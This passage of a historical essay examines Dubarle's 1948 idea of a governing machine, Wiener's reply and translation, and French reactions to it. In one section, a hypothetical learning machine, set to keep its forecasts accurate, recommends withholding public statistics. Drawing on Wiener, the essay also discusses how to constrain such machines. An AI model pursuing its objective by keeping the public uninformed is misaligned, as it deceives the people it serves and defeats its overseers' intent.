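The phrase "le meilleur des mondes", the French title of *Brave New World*, appears twice in the article, in the headlines and after the dilemma of ruin or cooperation. The novel (Huxley, 1932) describes a single World State whose motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". Its rulers breed people for their place in society and keep them content with drugs and conditioning.

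The closest parallels are in the foreword that Huxley wrote in 1946. He says that an efficient totalitarian state would rule people who "do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude", which corresponds to the deference Dubarle describes. He adds that propaganda had achieved its greatest successes by keeping silent about the truth, which corresponds to the unawareness Dubarle describes. Huxley also expected either several national totalitarian states or one that covered the world, unless people chose to decentralise, and Dubarle's machine could likewise serve several States or one. The foreword reached the general press, where Time's *New World Reconsidered* quoted its prediction that governments would sponsor vast inquiries into "the problem of happiness". But there is no evidence that Dubarle had read the foreword, and he could have known the novel without it.

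Huxley thought that only the sciences of life could radically change people, and the inventions he considered necessary included infant conditioning, better drugs and eugenics. Dubarle's State has none of these. It takes adults as they are and relies on what they don't know or won't dispute, so it would need much less new science.

The French phrase is also older than the novel. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that God had chosen the best of all possible worlds, and that its evils were part of the best whole. Wiener says he would choose Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics. Dubarle would certainly have known the older meaning, which suits a happiness that exists only in the total, but he may have been thinking only of Huxley.

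### Paris at the end of 1948

World government was in the Paris news when the article appeared. Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot, had given up his citizenship and declared himself a citizen of the world. In November he interrupted a United Nations session at the Palais de Chaillot to campaign for "one government for one world", as Engelsberg Ideas' *The liberation of France made the modern world* records. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kooky?*, he spoke for the people of Earth, who had no representative there.

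Davis had well-known supporters. TRANSCEND's *Garry Davis* lists the novelist Albert Camus, the Surrealist poet André Breton, the priest Abbé Pierre and Emmanuel Mounier, editor of the Catholic-inspired review *Esprit*. On 10 December, eighteen days before Dubarle's article, the Gisborne Herald's *"World Citizen's" Plea for World Regime* (1948) carried a report from Paris that H. V. Evatt, president of the UN Assembly, readily accepted world federation as an ultimate objective.

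The Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos, who had died in July, had also spoken out against machines. His *La France contre les robots* (*France Against the Robots*), published in France in 1947, attacked a civilisation of machines as an enemy of the inner life. Triclot connects Bernanos with an essay that *Esprit* published in 1950, but not with Dubarle's article. Dubarle mentions neither Bernanos nor Davis, and nothing shows that he drew on either, but they help explain why a world State and a revolt against machines would have been familiar to his readers.

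### Anthropologists and a philosopher

After the vision of hell, Dubarle ends by suggesting that it would "perhaps not be a bad thing" if the teams creating cybernetics added a few serious anthropologists to their technicians, and perhaps a philosopher curious about such matters.

The Americans had already done much of this. Wiener's introduction describes meetings in New York, paid for by the Josiah Macy Foundation, which began in the spring of 1946. Bateson and Mead took part as anthropologists, and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop came to assess the work's philosophical significance. Dubarle may have overlooked the passage or wanted such people in the laboratories as well as at meetings. He may also have meant a different kind of anthropologist. French scholars then usually called the study of other societies *ethnologie*, and for a Catholic philosopher *anthropologie* could mean an account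 of human nature.

Such colleagues might not have made the engineers more cautious. Bateson and Mead urged Wiener to apply cybernetics to society, but he held back. The group also included the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whom Wiener lists among those representing new work on opinion sampling and "the practice of opinion making".

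## What did Wiener answer, and what did his translation change?

Wiener (1950) answered Dubarle in his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He called the article "a very penetrating review" and translated its last four paragraphs almost in full. He left out the seven paragraphs on calculators and nerves, so his readers reach the governing machine without Dubarle's discussion of either.

In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener leads up to Dubarle's idea with a chess machine designed by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The machine would look two moves ahead, and further when the position was unsettled. Wiener accepts Shannon's guess that it would play like a strong amateur and perhaps like a master. In 1948 Wiener had expected his own machine to lose to any careful player, so he had moved towards Dubarle's higher estimate. Shannon also thought that such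 a machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations. Wiener takes this seriously because the theory of games had made a deep impression in Washington. He then introduces Dubarle's idea as the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

Dubarle's article in *Le Monde* grouped the governing machine with a reading aid for the blind and an automatic postal-cheque centre. In Wiener's book the machine looks like a weapon, although the only weapon mentioned in the translated passage is an anti-aircraft gun.

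### The French and the English

The table sets some of Wiener's phrases beside the French text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted.

| Dubarle's French | Literal meaning | Wiener's English |
|---|---|---|
| *mesures qu'il est possible de prendre* | measures that it is possible to take | "quantities which it is possible to measure" |
| *les phénomènes économiques ou les évolutions de l'opinion* | economic phenomena or changes in opinion | "the development of opinion" |
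| *la pensée déterministe, celle qui est à l'œuvre* in present calculating machines | deterministic thought, the kind at work in present calculating machines | "probabilistic, rather than deterministic thought, such as is exhibited" in modern computing machines |
| *définirait*, *permettraient* | would define, would allow | "will define", "will permit" |
| *des têtes et des appareils coutumiers de la politique* | of the customary heads and apparatus of politics | "of the brain", when it deals with the machinery of politics |
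| *"meilleur des mondes"* | *Brave New World* | "the best of worlds" |
| *un assez bon exemple* | a fairly good example | "a very good example" |

The change from measures to quantities is the most damaging. The mistake is understandable because *prendre des mesures* can mean either taking steps or taking measurements. But the machine has already collected its information, and the next sentence is about political decisions, so Dubarle must mean the steps that a government could take. Wiener's version therefore omits the possible measure *u* from the forecast P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *u*). Without *u*, a minister could learn from the forecast that bread will probably run short, but could not use it to compare a subsidy with rationing. The English then moves to a State apparatus for all political decisions without explaining how a forecast helps anyone to decide.

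Wiener's translation changes heads to brains, which makes the case for the machine look stronger. Dubarle was complaining about the politicians of 1948 and their organisations, which voters could replace, but Wiener made this a complaint about the human brain, which an election can't fix.

Wiener also made the machine sound more certain. Dubarle writes that it *would* define the State as the shrewdest player and the sole coordinator, and that these privileges *would* let the State corner everyone else if it *were* to acquire them scientifically. Wiener uses "will" both for how the machine defines the State as a player and for what the privileges let the State do. He also presents the State's role as coordinator as a fact that doesn't depend on the machine, writing that "the State is the only supreme co-ordinator". In the majority game, the State's power came from exclusive control over agreements,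 which somebody had to take from the others. A reader of the English could easily suppose that every State already has that control.

The sentence about determinism is merely unclear. It can mean that modern computers already think in probabilities, whereas Dubarle called them deterministic.

Two other changes in Wiener's translation do little harm. It omits economic phenomena from Dubarle's examples of statistical regularity, but the next sentence still mentions production and the market. It also loses the reference to Huxley, though the sarcasm is still clear.

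Wiener also changed how strongly the article presents some of its evidence. Dubarle calls the predictor "a proof" that forecasting human affairs is possible, and writes that the chess machine "is enough to establish" that a machine can find a good decision. Wiener translates these phrases as "an example" and "is considered to establish". His wording is more accurate, and he knew how poorly his own predictor had done, though nothing shows that he meant to correct Dubarle. His change to the Gallup example makes it less accurate. Faulty samples explain a good part of the polls' failure in 1948, so even "fairly good" was generous.

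### Leaders, players and partners

Dubarle uses three words for the people in the game, and Wiener translates all of them as "player". A *joueur* is a player. A *partenaire* is anyone who takes part, and Dubarle uses it for the mass of people whose reactions change the rules. A *meneur* is a leader. A *meneur de jeu* directs the play, and in politics a *meneur* is often a ringleader.

The translation changes what kind of game politics is. Dubarle's game has a fairly large number of *meneurs*, who might be a few dozen party chiefs, bankers and union leaders. They can make deals with one another, so coalitions matter a great deal. Wiener writes of "a very large number of players", which suggests a whole electorate. Averages are more useful for forecasting an electorate than a few dozen leaders. Wiener also assigns the many players and the complex data to "other games", so these no longer appear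 to be difficulties of politics.

Wiener's translation also changes the description of the State. Dubarle calls it *le meneur le plus avisé*, the shrewdest of the leaders, which Wiener translates as "the best-informed player". Being well informed is a smaller advantage than being shrewd, since a chess player can see every piece on the board and still play badly.

Dubarle's first condition for stability is that informed players exploit an unaware public, but he does not explain why those players would not fight among themselves. Wiener's translation has only one "skilled player", which removes the problem. The English is more coherent here than the French, but it describes a dictator, while Dubarle's words also fit a group of rival parties or newspaper owners.

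Dubarle's second condition is that people willingly rely on one or a few *meneurs de jeu*, the people who run the game. In Wiener's translation, they refer their decisions to other players who have arbitrary privileges. The condition is more plausible in French, because deferring to someone who runs the game seems less odd than deferring to someone who is playing against you.

### Who would be in control?

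Wiener begins his reply by rejecting the fear that the governing machine might take control of humanity by itself. He considers it far too crude, with less than a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposive behaviour. He sees a "quite different" danger, that a person or group might use such machines, helpless in themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. He adds that leaders might also govern without the machines, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been "conceived mechanically".

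But Dubarle had not claimed that the machine would rule by itself. In his article the machine serves the State, informed players exploit the public, and leaders hold arbitrary privileges. He comes closest to describing a machine out of control in a passage about a calculator that goes mad, which Wiener did not translate. Dubarle had therefore largely described the danger that Wiener calls quite different. A reader who knows the article only through Wiener's reply could easily think that Dubarle feared a revolt of the machines.

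Wiener had worried about the concentration of power before he read Dubarle. In *Cybernetics* he mentioned people who hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the new science's contribution to that concentration. He called this "a very slight hope".

Wiener's remark about mechanical techniques adds the point that a government could behave like the machine without having one. For example, a housing office that gives each family points for income and number of children, and ignores everything else about them, governs mechanically even if clerks add up the points by hand. Dubarle does not say this outright, although his two conditions for stability are political and need no computer either.

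Wiener says that he is underlining a warning by the English novelist Samuel Butler. In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagines machines that cannot act alone but conquer mankind by using people as their organs. The comparison is a little strange, because Wiener fears the reverse, that people will use machines. Wiener also advises against taking Butler too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave.

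### The range of human behaviour

According to Wiener, we are safe so far because the machine cannot yet take account of the "vast range of probability" in human affairs. He writes that it could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where the statistical differences between individuals had vanished. In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder. It tends to increase in a closed system until everything is at the same temperature and nothing more can happen, a state known as heat death. Wiener is thinking of a society that has become equally uniform.

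The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because individual differences can cancel out in the total without disappearing. The molecules in a gas at a uniform temperature move at very different speeds, yet a physicist can predict the pressure accurately without knowing the speed of any one of them. An insurance company can likewise forecast the number of house fires next year even though its customers are very different from one another.

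Even if all voters were alike, the machine's forecasts would never settle if voters reacted strongly to each one. Wiener addresses how much people differ, but he adds nothing to what Dubarle had said about how they react to forecasts.

His objection is stronger when a single person or an unusual event matters. A forecast based on averages may miss the one official who leaks the plan or the trader who thinks of founding a mutual bank.

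Wiener thinks the machine could rule only a society that had lost its variety, while Dubarle thinks the society would have to have lost its awareness or independence. Wiener is reassured because society has not yet reached that state, but Dubarle is alarmed because informed players might bring about the conditions they need. Wiener's use of "so far" and "yet" allows for this possibility, though he does not ask whether a government might deliberately make its people more alike.

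### A governing machine made of people

Wiener then argued that a governing machine of a sort was already running. Governments were developing new ideas of war, economic conflict and propaganda from von Neumann's theory of games, and some agencies were determined to apply it to attack and defence. Wiener thought the Russians had improved the theory by considering the players' psychological limits, particularly how soon they tire. He therefore saw a kind of *machine à gouverner* on both sides of the Cold War. In each country it consisted of a mechanical technique and a "machine-like group of men" who applied it, not a single machine that made policy.

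Wiener's claim about the Russians is close to a guess, because he says the evidence lies more in their deeds than in their words but describes none of the deeds. His definition is also very broad. It covers a staff that calculates how to deal with one foreign enemy, which is much less than Dubarle's machine would do. Wiener's example supports the fear that officials will make policy mechanically, but it isn't evidence that a State could defeat all the other players in its own country.

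Wiener had good reasons to doubt game theory itself. In *Cybernetics* he had called its perfectly intelligent and ruthless player "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts", and he expected most coalitions to end in betrayal. If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, the greatest reward goes to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. In the long run, even the cleverest player must expect ruin. In a chapter added in 1961, Wiener also argues that the theory makes players too cautious, because it tells them to prepare for a perfect opponent. Napoleon beat the Austrians in Italy partly because he knew how hidebound their generals were, and a commander who assumed they would play perfectly would have missed the chance.

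Von Neumann could have answered the earlier of these criticisms in his review of the book, *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine* (von Neumann, 1949). He complained that some specialists would find feedback overemphasised, but he mentioned games in only one neutral sentence.

The instability of coalitions is probably the best objection to Dubarle's claim that the State could force everyone to choose between ruin and cooperation, but Wiener does not use it in his reply. He may have been thinking more about what governments would do with game theory than about whether it was true, and a false theory can do a lot of harm if generals believe it. The Cold War also had two main players, and game theory works best with two players. Its strongest results still require their interests to be directly opposed. Those of the two blocs were not, since both would have lost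 a nuclear war.

### Know-how and "know-what"

Wiener agrees with Dubarle that cybernetics needs anthropologists and philosophers, and he gives them a more definite task. He says scientists must find out what human nature is and what purposes are built into it, even when they use that knowledge as soldiers or statesmen. They must also know "why we wish to control" man.

This leads Wiener to distinguish know-how from what he calls "know-what". American newspapers had boasted of the country's know-how ever since the atomic bomb. Know-what is the ability to decide which purposes are worth pursuing, and Wiener thought Americans had very little of it. His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, a piano that plays itself. After a week or two it was clear that he had no particular interest in the music but was fascinated by the mechanism.

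Dubarle had not said who would decide what problem the governing machine should solve. Wiener sees that somebody has to, and that skill in building the machine doesn't help with that decision. But he writes as if a country could have "know-what", or knowledge of what its purposes should be, in the same way a person can. The miners and the Treasury may each know exactly what they want to happen to a coal mine but want different things, and Wiener offers no way to choose between them.

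### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

Wiener uses two stories to illustrate what can happen to people who accept a machine's decisions without asking about the principles behind them. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic paw to wish for money, and an agent of his son's employer brings him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at work. (Wiener gives the sum as a hundred pounds, but it is two hundred in Jacobs's story.) In the *One Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and releases an angry genie.

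Wiener compares the paw to a machine that cannot learn. Such a machine is completely literal-minded, so its owners must examine the rules it follows before they let it decide anything. He compares the djinnee to a machine that bases its decisions on what it has learned. Such a machine is "in no way" obliged to make decisions that we would have made or would accept.

Both kinds of machine would be dangerous in government. If officials told a machine of the first kind to raise average well-being, it could approve a measure that makes 99 people slightly better off and ruins one, because the measure meets that instruction. If they told a learning machine to keep its forecasts accurate, it may learn that forecasts are more accurate when the public knows less, and recommend that the government stop publishing economic figures. That would lead to Dubarle's first condition, an ignorant public, even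 though nobody had asked for it.

Earlier in the same chapter, Wiener explains how a designer might limit a learning machine by making some features of its behaviour preferences, which experience may change, and others constraints, which are fixed. If the rules of chess are only preferences, the machine may change without notice into one that does "a totally different task". If they are constraints, it can still learn better tactics but will always play chess. Constraints are harder to set for a governing machine because the rules of Dubarle's human game are incomplete and change as people play, whereas the laws of chess fit on a few pages. A designer could build in some limits, such as a ban on withholding public statistics, but could hardly think of every limit in advance.

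The warning about the djinnee seems to contradict Wiener's assurance, a few pages earlier, that the machine will not take control by itself. The two are compatible if the assurance is about the crude machines of the early 1950s. Wiener thought a chess machine that could learn was probably not very far off. In the 1961 chapter of *Cybernetics* he reported a draughts program that learned to beat its programmer fairly consistently after ten to twenty hours. A learning machine also does not need to seize power to do harm, because people may hand their decisions over to it.

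Even so, the djinnee does not fit the reply to Dubarle very well, because there Wiener traces the danger to the people who use the machine. But a learning machine could give even a well-meaning government a result that neither the ruler nor the engineers intended. This goes further than anything in Dubarle's article, where the injustice is deliberate.

Wiener still holds people responsible, because they chose to rely on the machine. He extends the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations, because they too give the right answers only to people who ask the right questions.

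This makes it difficult to accept Pontoizeau's (2016) reading of the reply in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*. He finds Wiener's position very close to scientific neutrality, the view that scientists make the tools and politicians answer for how they use them. The sentence about what "man makes of" the machine does sound like that view, but Wiener counted laboratories among the dangerous organisations and refused to do any more military research after the war. Pontoizeau also describes a fierce debate between Wiener and Dubarle, which is hard to find in a reply that praises the article and mostly agrees with it.

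### The editions of 1950 and 1954

Most readers of Wiener's reply know it from the revised edition. That version refers to what "the developments of the 1950s" had already shown about the theory of games, so Wiener must have reworked at least that passage.

Wiener considerably changed the book around the Dubarle passage between the 1950 and 1954 editions. In his introduction to the 1989 reprint, Steve Heims quotes sentences from the first edition in which Wiener criticised organisations where all orders come from above and nothing returns. Wiener attributed this ideal to many fascists and to strong men in business and government, and he devoted the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". In the 1954 preface, he gave it a different theme, the influence on modern life of Willard Gibbs, the American physicist who helped to bring probability into physics. Dubarle's Leviathan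 fits better in the 1950 edition, where it supports the protest.

Heims finds the second edition tidier and less political, and he misses the bluntness of the first, though he says several chapters are essentially the same. He connects the change with the political climate of 1954, when the US government declared the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk and a publisher might well have preferred a safer subject. Wiener was also busy with other work and not very interested in the revision.

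Mark Stahlman, who says that Wiener was his godfather, goes further. In *cybernetics and the Internet*, a mailing list post signed Newmedia (2006), he calls the two editions "practically different books" and concludes that Wiener rewrote the first because he had decided it was too late to warn anyone. But Wiener explains in the revised text that since the first edition he had attended two large meetings with business managers, had found many of them aware of the social dangers of automation, and no longer felt as thoroughly pessimistic.

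Stahlman also says that translators used the 1954 edition. This cannot be true of the first French translation, by Pierre-Yves Mistoulon, which Johnson dates to 1952. The French edition that Pontoizeau quotes contains the passage about the business managers, so it follows the revised text. But it gives Dubarle's paragraphs in his original French, without the changes Wiener made in English.

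## What did Dubarle and other French readers make of the idea in the 1950s?

Dubarle backed away from the idea of a governing machine in 1950, the year Wiener replied to him. That September, the review *Esprit* published four essays on "thinking machines", including a twenty-one-page essay by Dubarle titled "Idées scientifiques actuelles et domination des faits humains" ("Current scientific ideas and the mastery of human facts"). He wrote that various books and articles had led educated readers to expect science to master human affairs in all their complexity and finally make rational government possible. His own article in *Le Monde* was surely one of them. He told these readers that the resources for scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that "we have time ahead of us to think about it".

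Triclot, who quotes these passages, finds that two of the other contributors, the mathematician Georges Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard, also wanted to lower expectations. All three thought people had promised far too much for cybernetics. Dubarle turned to a narrower question, how much of human affairs mathematics could describe, and approached it using cybernetics and game theory together.

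Dubarle had hardly changed his mind about whether anyone could build the machine, since even in 1948 he had not expected it soon. His tone had changed, and so had his view of what readers should worry about. "Time to think" is a good answer to fears about the machine but a poor one to fears about the Leviathan, which could arise first.

Dubarle left the political attack in *Esprit* to somebody else, as Triclot says, but he went on writing about what science was doing to people. In 1953 he published *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne* (*Scientific Humanism and Christian Reason*), which Futuribles lists first among his books. It collects five lectures and articles from 1950 to 1952 on subjects including cybernetics and nuclear energy. In it he looks to Christian doctrine for a way out of the crisis of scientific humanism.

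### Béguin and the technocrats

Albert Béguin, who had just succeeded Emmanuel Mounier as editor of *Esprit*, was also the literary executor of Georges Bernanos, the novelist who had attacked the civilisation of machines, according to Communio's *Albert Béguin*. The two legacies were hard to reconcile because Mounier and Bernanos had argued in public about science and technology. Horák (1992), in *Emmanuel Mounier a Georges Bernanos*, presents their dispute as one for and against modernism. Triclot finds Béguin wavering between Bernanos's denunciations and Mounier's less hostile view.

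According to Triclot, Dubarle's article in *Le Monde* inspired Béguin's essay "L'âge des robots" ("The age of robots"). Béguin described an inhuman, Kafkaesque city "where the only joy would be to see that everything works well". He blamed a "race of technocrats" who put themselves above political ideas and forms of government and wanted to lead societies by measurable efficiency and "sovereign statistics" alone.

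Béguin's complaint differs from Dubarle's. He objects to rule by experts, whereas the leaders of Dubarle's Leviathan might be party chiefs with no technical expertise. Dubarle also tied the danger to forecasting, but Béguin's objection would be just as strong if the technocrats' forecasts were always wrong. His criticism is therefore harder to refute by pointing to the limits of computers, and it applies to any ministry that decides by numbers. But Béguin does not explain why such a government would need injustice, and that explanation was the most original part of Dubarle's argument.

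### Guilbaud and the philosophers

Guilbaud, who introduced game theory to France, wrote a short book on cybernetics for the general public in 1954. Johnson says Guilbaud tried to correct popular mistakes about the science. People confused it with robots, "intelligent" machines and anything electronic, and some accounts had even turned *servo-mécanismes* into *cerveaux mécaniques*, mechanical brains.

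A servomechanism is a device in which a weak signal directs a powerful motor, as when a light touch on a steering wheel turns a heavy rudder. Guilbaud explained it through *asservissement*, the French engineers' word for this kind of control, which literally means enslavement. One part determines the form of the work and the other carries it out, or, in his words, the master commands and the slave gets tired. Guilbaud used the image to explain why engineers separate the source of energy from the source of the orders, not to argue against the governing machine.

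Pierre de Latil, a science journalist whose *La Pensée artificielle* (1953) was the first French book on cybernetics, went further than Guilbaud and argued that computers did not strictly belong to the field, despite their part in its early history. This would have surprised readers who had learned about cybernetics from Dubarle's article in *Le Monde*, which is mostly about computers.

Sunseri (2023), in *"Ciberneretica" simondoniana*, reports that the philosopher Raymond Ruyer found cybernetics too deterministic and complained that it did not explain where information comes from. The first objection is hard to apply to Dubarle, who had said that a machine for human affairs would have to work with probabilities. The second is a bigger problem for him, because of inventions like the traders' mutual bank.

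Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, rejected the choice between people and machines. In a psychology course at Poitiers in 1956, he said the problem was to couple a human being and a machine in one working unit, with signals that both could use. His example was aiming a gun, where he saw the two exchanging signals rather than one replacing the other. Dubarle's own anti-aircraft example leaves out the gunner. Officials would likewise work with a governing machine, and they would have to understand its forecasts well enough to notice a bad one.

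### The circle and the conference

Some French scientists disapproved of popular articles like Dubarle's, according to Sunseri, who follows Segal's history of information theory. They knew Wiener's work through research groups at the CNRS and disliked the press's interest in applying it to human affairs. Dubarle still associated with these scientists, and their disapproval may have encouraged his caution in 1950, though nothing he wrote confirms this.

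Dubarle joined the Cercle d'études cybernétiques (Circle for Cybernetic Studies), which Triclot calls the first learned society for the subject. Robert Vallée, a young engineer, proposed the group to two laboratory colleagues in 1949. Sunseri, citing the historian Ronan Le Roux, says that it took two years to get going, which explains why historians give different founding dates. Johnson counts fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. De Broglie was honorary president, and Wiener accepted membership but seldom took part. Guilbaud, Latil and Couffignal were also members, so Dubarle could discuss the governing machine with the people best placed to correct him.

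Couffignal also organised a large conference in Paris on calculating machines and human thought. It ran from 8 to 13 January, according to its programme, CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951). De Broglie chaired the first section, on large calculating machines, where Howard Aiken of Harvard reported on three of his own machines. Wiener and the British cyberneticians Ross Ashby and Grey Walter also attended.

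The participants did not agree on what a machine was and asked the Cercle to keep working on the question. Couffignal objected to basing a theory of machines on Turing's universal machine, and wanted to study only machines that somebody had built. He warned that those who started from mathematics and imagined a machine risked the disappointment that physicists had suffered with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and seems to produce useful energy without using any. Turing's idea survived this objection very well, but it is fair to raise the objection against the governing machine, since Dubarle's case for it rested partly on a chess-playing machine that nobody had built.

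### Social mathematics

In 1956 Guilbaud got a place to work on the mathematics of human affairs at the Paris school that later became the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales. Rosenstiehl (2013), in *Mathematics and the Ecole des Hautes Etudes en Sciences Sociales*, recalls that the historian Lucien Febvre asked Guilbaud what he wanted to do, and Guilbaud answered "Social mathematics, à la Condorcet".

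The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, had studied voting. His best-known discovery is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to find the best decision. Suppose three ministers rank three uses for the same money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister 1** | Roads | Schools | Housing |
| **Minister 2** | Schools | Housing | Roads |
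| **Minister 3** | Housing | Roads | Schools |

Two of the three prefer roads to schools, two prefer schools to housing, and two prefer housing to roads. Whatever the government chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Even with all three rankings recorded accurately, a machine could not identify the majority's preferred plan, because there isn't one. This problem concerns purposes, and it remains even if nobody forms a coalition or reacts to a forecast. Combining preferences was the subject of a CNRS conference in 1967.

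Rosenstiehl, who joined the group in 1960, also tells a story that Guilbaud liked to repeat. The historian Fernand Braudel once showed Guilbaud some series of figures, such as the water level of the Nile and the price of wheat, and asked whether he could make something of them. Nothing came of it, "as there was no question". The governing machine would also have needed somebody to give it a definite problem.

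The group was equally modest about game theory. Rosenstiehl writes that it did not show how a player must play, only how he can reason about his own choices and his opponents' at the same time. His description is right for the majority game but too modest for games between two players with opposed interests, since the kicker in the penalty example can work out exactly how often to shoot each way. In both cases, game theory falls well short of what Dubarle had expected from it in 1948.

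Dubarle worked with this group. Rosenstiehl's English text lists him among logicians who "attacked the praxeology", the study of rational action. "Attacked" is probably a literal translation of *s'attaquer à*, to tackle, so the phrase more likely means that he worked on the subject than that he opposed it. In the early 1960s, according to Triclot, he attended Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems. He also sat on the terminology committee of the French operations research society, whose first president was Guilbaud. Operations research uses mathematics to make practical decisions, such as how many spare parts a railway should keep in stock. It does a small part of what Dubarle had imagined for the State, on problems where managers can usually agree on what they want.

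### The Communist criticism

French Communists had a separate quarrel with cybernetics, which began mildly. In April 1948, the Marxist journalist Jacques Bergier published an article in *Les Lettres françaises* on Soviet plans for automation (cited in Segal, *Programmer un pays*, 2009). According to the subtitle, robots would soon replace workers, but Bergier was not very critical and called the change a revolution even more important than the atomic age.

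The tone hardened with the Cold War. In April 1952 a Soviet article described cybernetics as a "science" of obscurantists, and others followed. Segal gives several reasons for the hostility:

- The theory came from the United States.
- Its analogies between brains and machines looked like philosophical idealism, and Wiener had written that "information is information, not matter or energy", adding that no materialism could survive without admitting it.
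- The idea of self-regulating systems could serve to justify the market, where supply and demand are supposed to balance without a plan.

In 1953, André Lentin published "La Cybernétique : problèmes réels et mystification" ("Cybernetics: real problems and mystification") in the French Marxist review *La Pensée*. Even in the title, he accepted that some of the problems were real.

Dubarle feared a State that could force everyone to cooperate with its plan. The economic critics had nearly the opposite fear, of a theory that might make planning look unnecessary. Both fears have some basis in cybernetics, since a thermostat can stand for a market in which prices correct themselves or for a planning office that measures output and adjusts its orders.

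Historians disagree about how substantial the French campaign against cybernetics was. Triclot describes the Communist press of the 1950s as extremely critical. Moatti thinks Marxist criticism of cybernetics was little developed in France, probably because Marxists still believed machines would free workers. Moatti writes mainly about the 1960s and 1970s, which explains part of the difference. The Soviet position had changed quickly. In November 1954 the philosopher Arnošt Kolman told a Communist Party academy in Moscow that the West would hardly spend enormous sums on cybernetics just to discredit Soviet psychology. He added that de Broglie, one of the greatest living physicists, had presided over the Paris conference of 1951. *La Pensée* printed Kolman's lecture in 1956, three years after Lentin's article.

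### Did the article help to define the computer in France?

Triclot argues that Dubarle's fiction did more than express a fear. He writes that the governing machine, without its frightening side, was one of the main French definitions of the computer, and perhaps the main one, as a tool for managing organisations rationally. When almost nobody has used a new machine, people need some idea of what it is for, and a frightening story can provide one. Readers alarmed by Dubarle's Leviathan also learned that a computer might run a postal-cheque centre.

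This thesis contains two claims: that the article reflected how people in France already thought about computers, and that it affected how they thought afterwards. The first claim has good support. Dubarle probably took the idea of management machines from Couffignal, who had modelled his own calculator on an office. Le Roux's *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines* (2009) dates Couffignal's general theory of machines to 1938, ten years before Dubarle's article. If either man influenced the other in 1948, Couffignal influenced Dubarle.

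To support the second claim, we would want evidence of an engineer, manager or official who took the idea from *Le Monde*. The clearest borrower Triclot names is Béguin, who took up the nightmare and attacked the management. Dubarle's place in the Cercle and on the terminology committee gave him a chance to influence important people, but his own views had changed by then, and IBM had named the *ordinateur* in 1955.

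The rest of the evidence consists of similarities. In 1963 Couffignal defined cybernetics as the art of making action effective, which is much closer to management than Wiener's "control and communication". That same year, Philippe Dreyfus introduced *informatique*, the French word for computing, in a journal called *Gestion* (*Management*). Both facts fit Triclot's account of how the French saw computers. But Couffignal had already been thinking about the organisation of work for years, and nothing connects Dreyfus's word with Dubarle.

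Latil opened his 1953 book by ranking cybernetics above the atomic revolution, much as Dubarle had ranked the new calculators above the bomb. Latil may not have taken the idea from Dubarle, since Bergier had made a similar comparison eight months before Dubarle did.

The French interest in management also has other explanations. Johnson finds that Latil, Guilbaud and the science writer Albert Ducrocq all reminded readers that Ampère had used the word "cybernetics" first, for the science of government. They did so partly to give an American science French origins, but this also linked cybernetics with government independently of Dubarle. Le Roux, whom Sunseri quotes, stresses that France had missed the war effort behind cybernetics in Britain and the United States. Guilbaud's group found its contacts largely in the Ministry of Finance, the electricity and gas companies and the railways, which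 had budgets and timetables to manage regardless of Dubarle's article in *Le Monde*.

To support his view of Dubarle, Triclot cites Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003), which traces the British computer back to administrative work. But the British came to use computers for management without Dubarle's article. The catering firm J. Lyons was using one for office work in 1951. The French might well have come to use computers for management without the article too.

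Triclot calls the attempt to imagine a technology's future through a hostile fiction largely shaky, and he thinks it had already split in *Esprit*, where Béguin kept the politics and Dubarle the mathematics. The governing machine therefore had less than two years in which it could have shaped French computing directly. The CNRS's computer project in those years was Couffignal's, and he had chosen its design before Dubarle's article appeared.

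## How has the article been read since, and has anyone built such a machine?

The phrase *machines à gouverner* appeared again in *Le Monde* on 11 October 1980, in a column by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the ENA, the school that trained France's senior civil servants. Kalfon does not mention Dubarle and may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. He worried about files on particular people, whereas Dubarle's machine works with averages.

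Kalfon counted 120,000 automated files in France and said that another 120,000 appeared every year. Each office records only one side of a person, so it deals with what he calls abstract people. Linking the files would produce a complete profile, an ideal image that the person might feel encouraged to live up to. France had already had to control such links. Kalfon also saw a problem in what a computer can deduce. He wrote that it could use today's identity photograph to produce a picture of the same face in twenty-five years. An official could then confront people with information about themselves that they had never given or even suspected. Kalfon asked whether the law would have to control deduction too.

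He was less worried than Dubarle about the machines themselves. He argued that people still choose the questions, and that a governing machine makes its owners more efficient but not wiser. But he also wrote that computers "tighten the net", because people can no longer slip through the gaps that slow offices once left. This point supplies something missing from Dubarle's account. In the invented example of the trader and the State, the State gained more from noticing disobedience than from playing well, and linked files are very good for this.

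Pièces et main d'œuvre, a collective that reprints both texts, was writing in October 2021, when people in France had to show a health pass on their phones to enter many public places. The collective traces a development from 1948 through 1980 to the green or red light of the pass, and concludes that the machine now governs us. The connection is less direct than it suggests, since Dubarle wrote about forecasting, Kalfon about records and the collective about access.

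### The dream without the warning

Other readers took a single sentence from the article, in which Dubarle says we can dream of a time when the governing machine would make up for the obvious failings of politicians and their organisations, "for good or ill, who knows?". The anonymous French collective Tiqqun put this sentence at the top of its 2001 essay *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*. The front page of an English web edition of the essay carries only this sentence and one other quotation.

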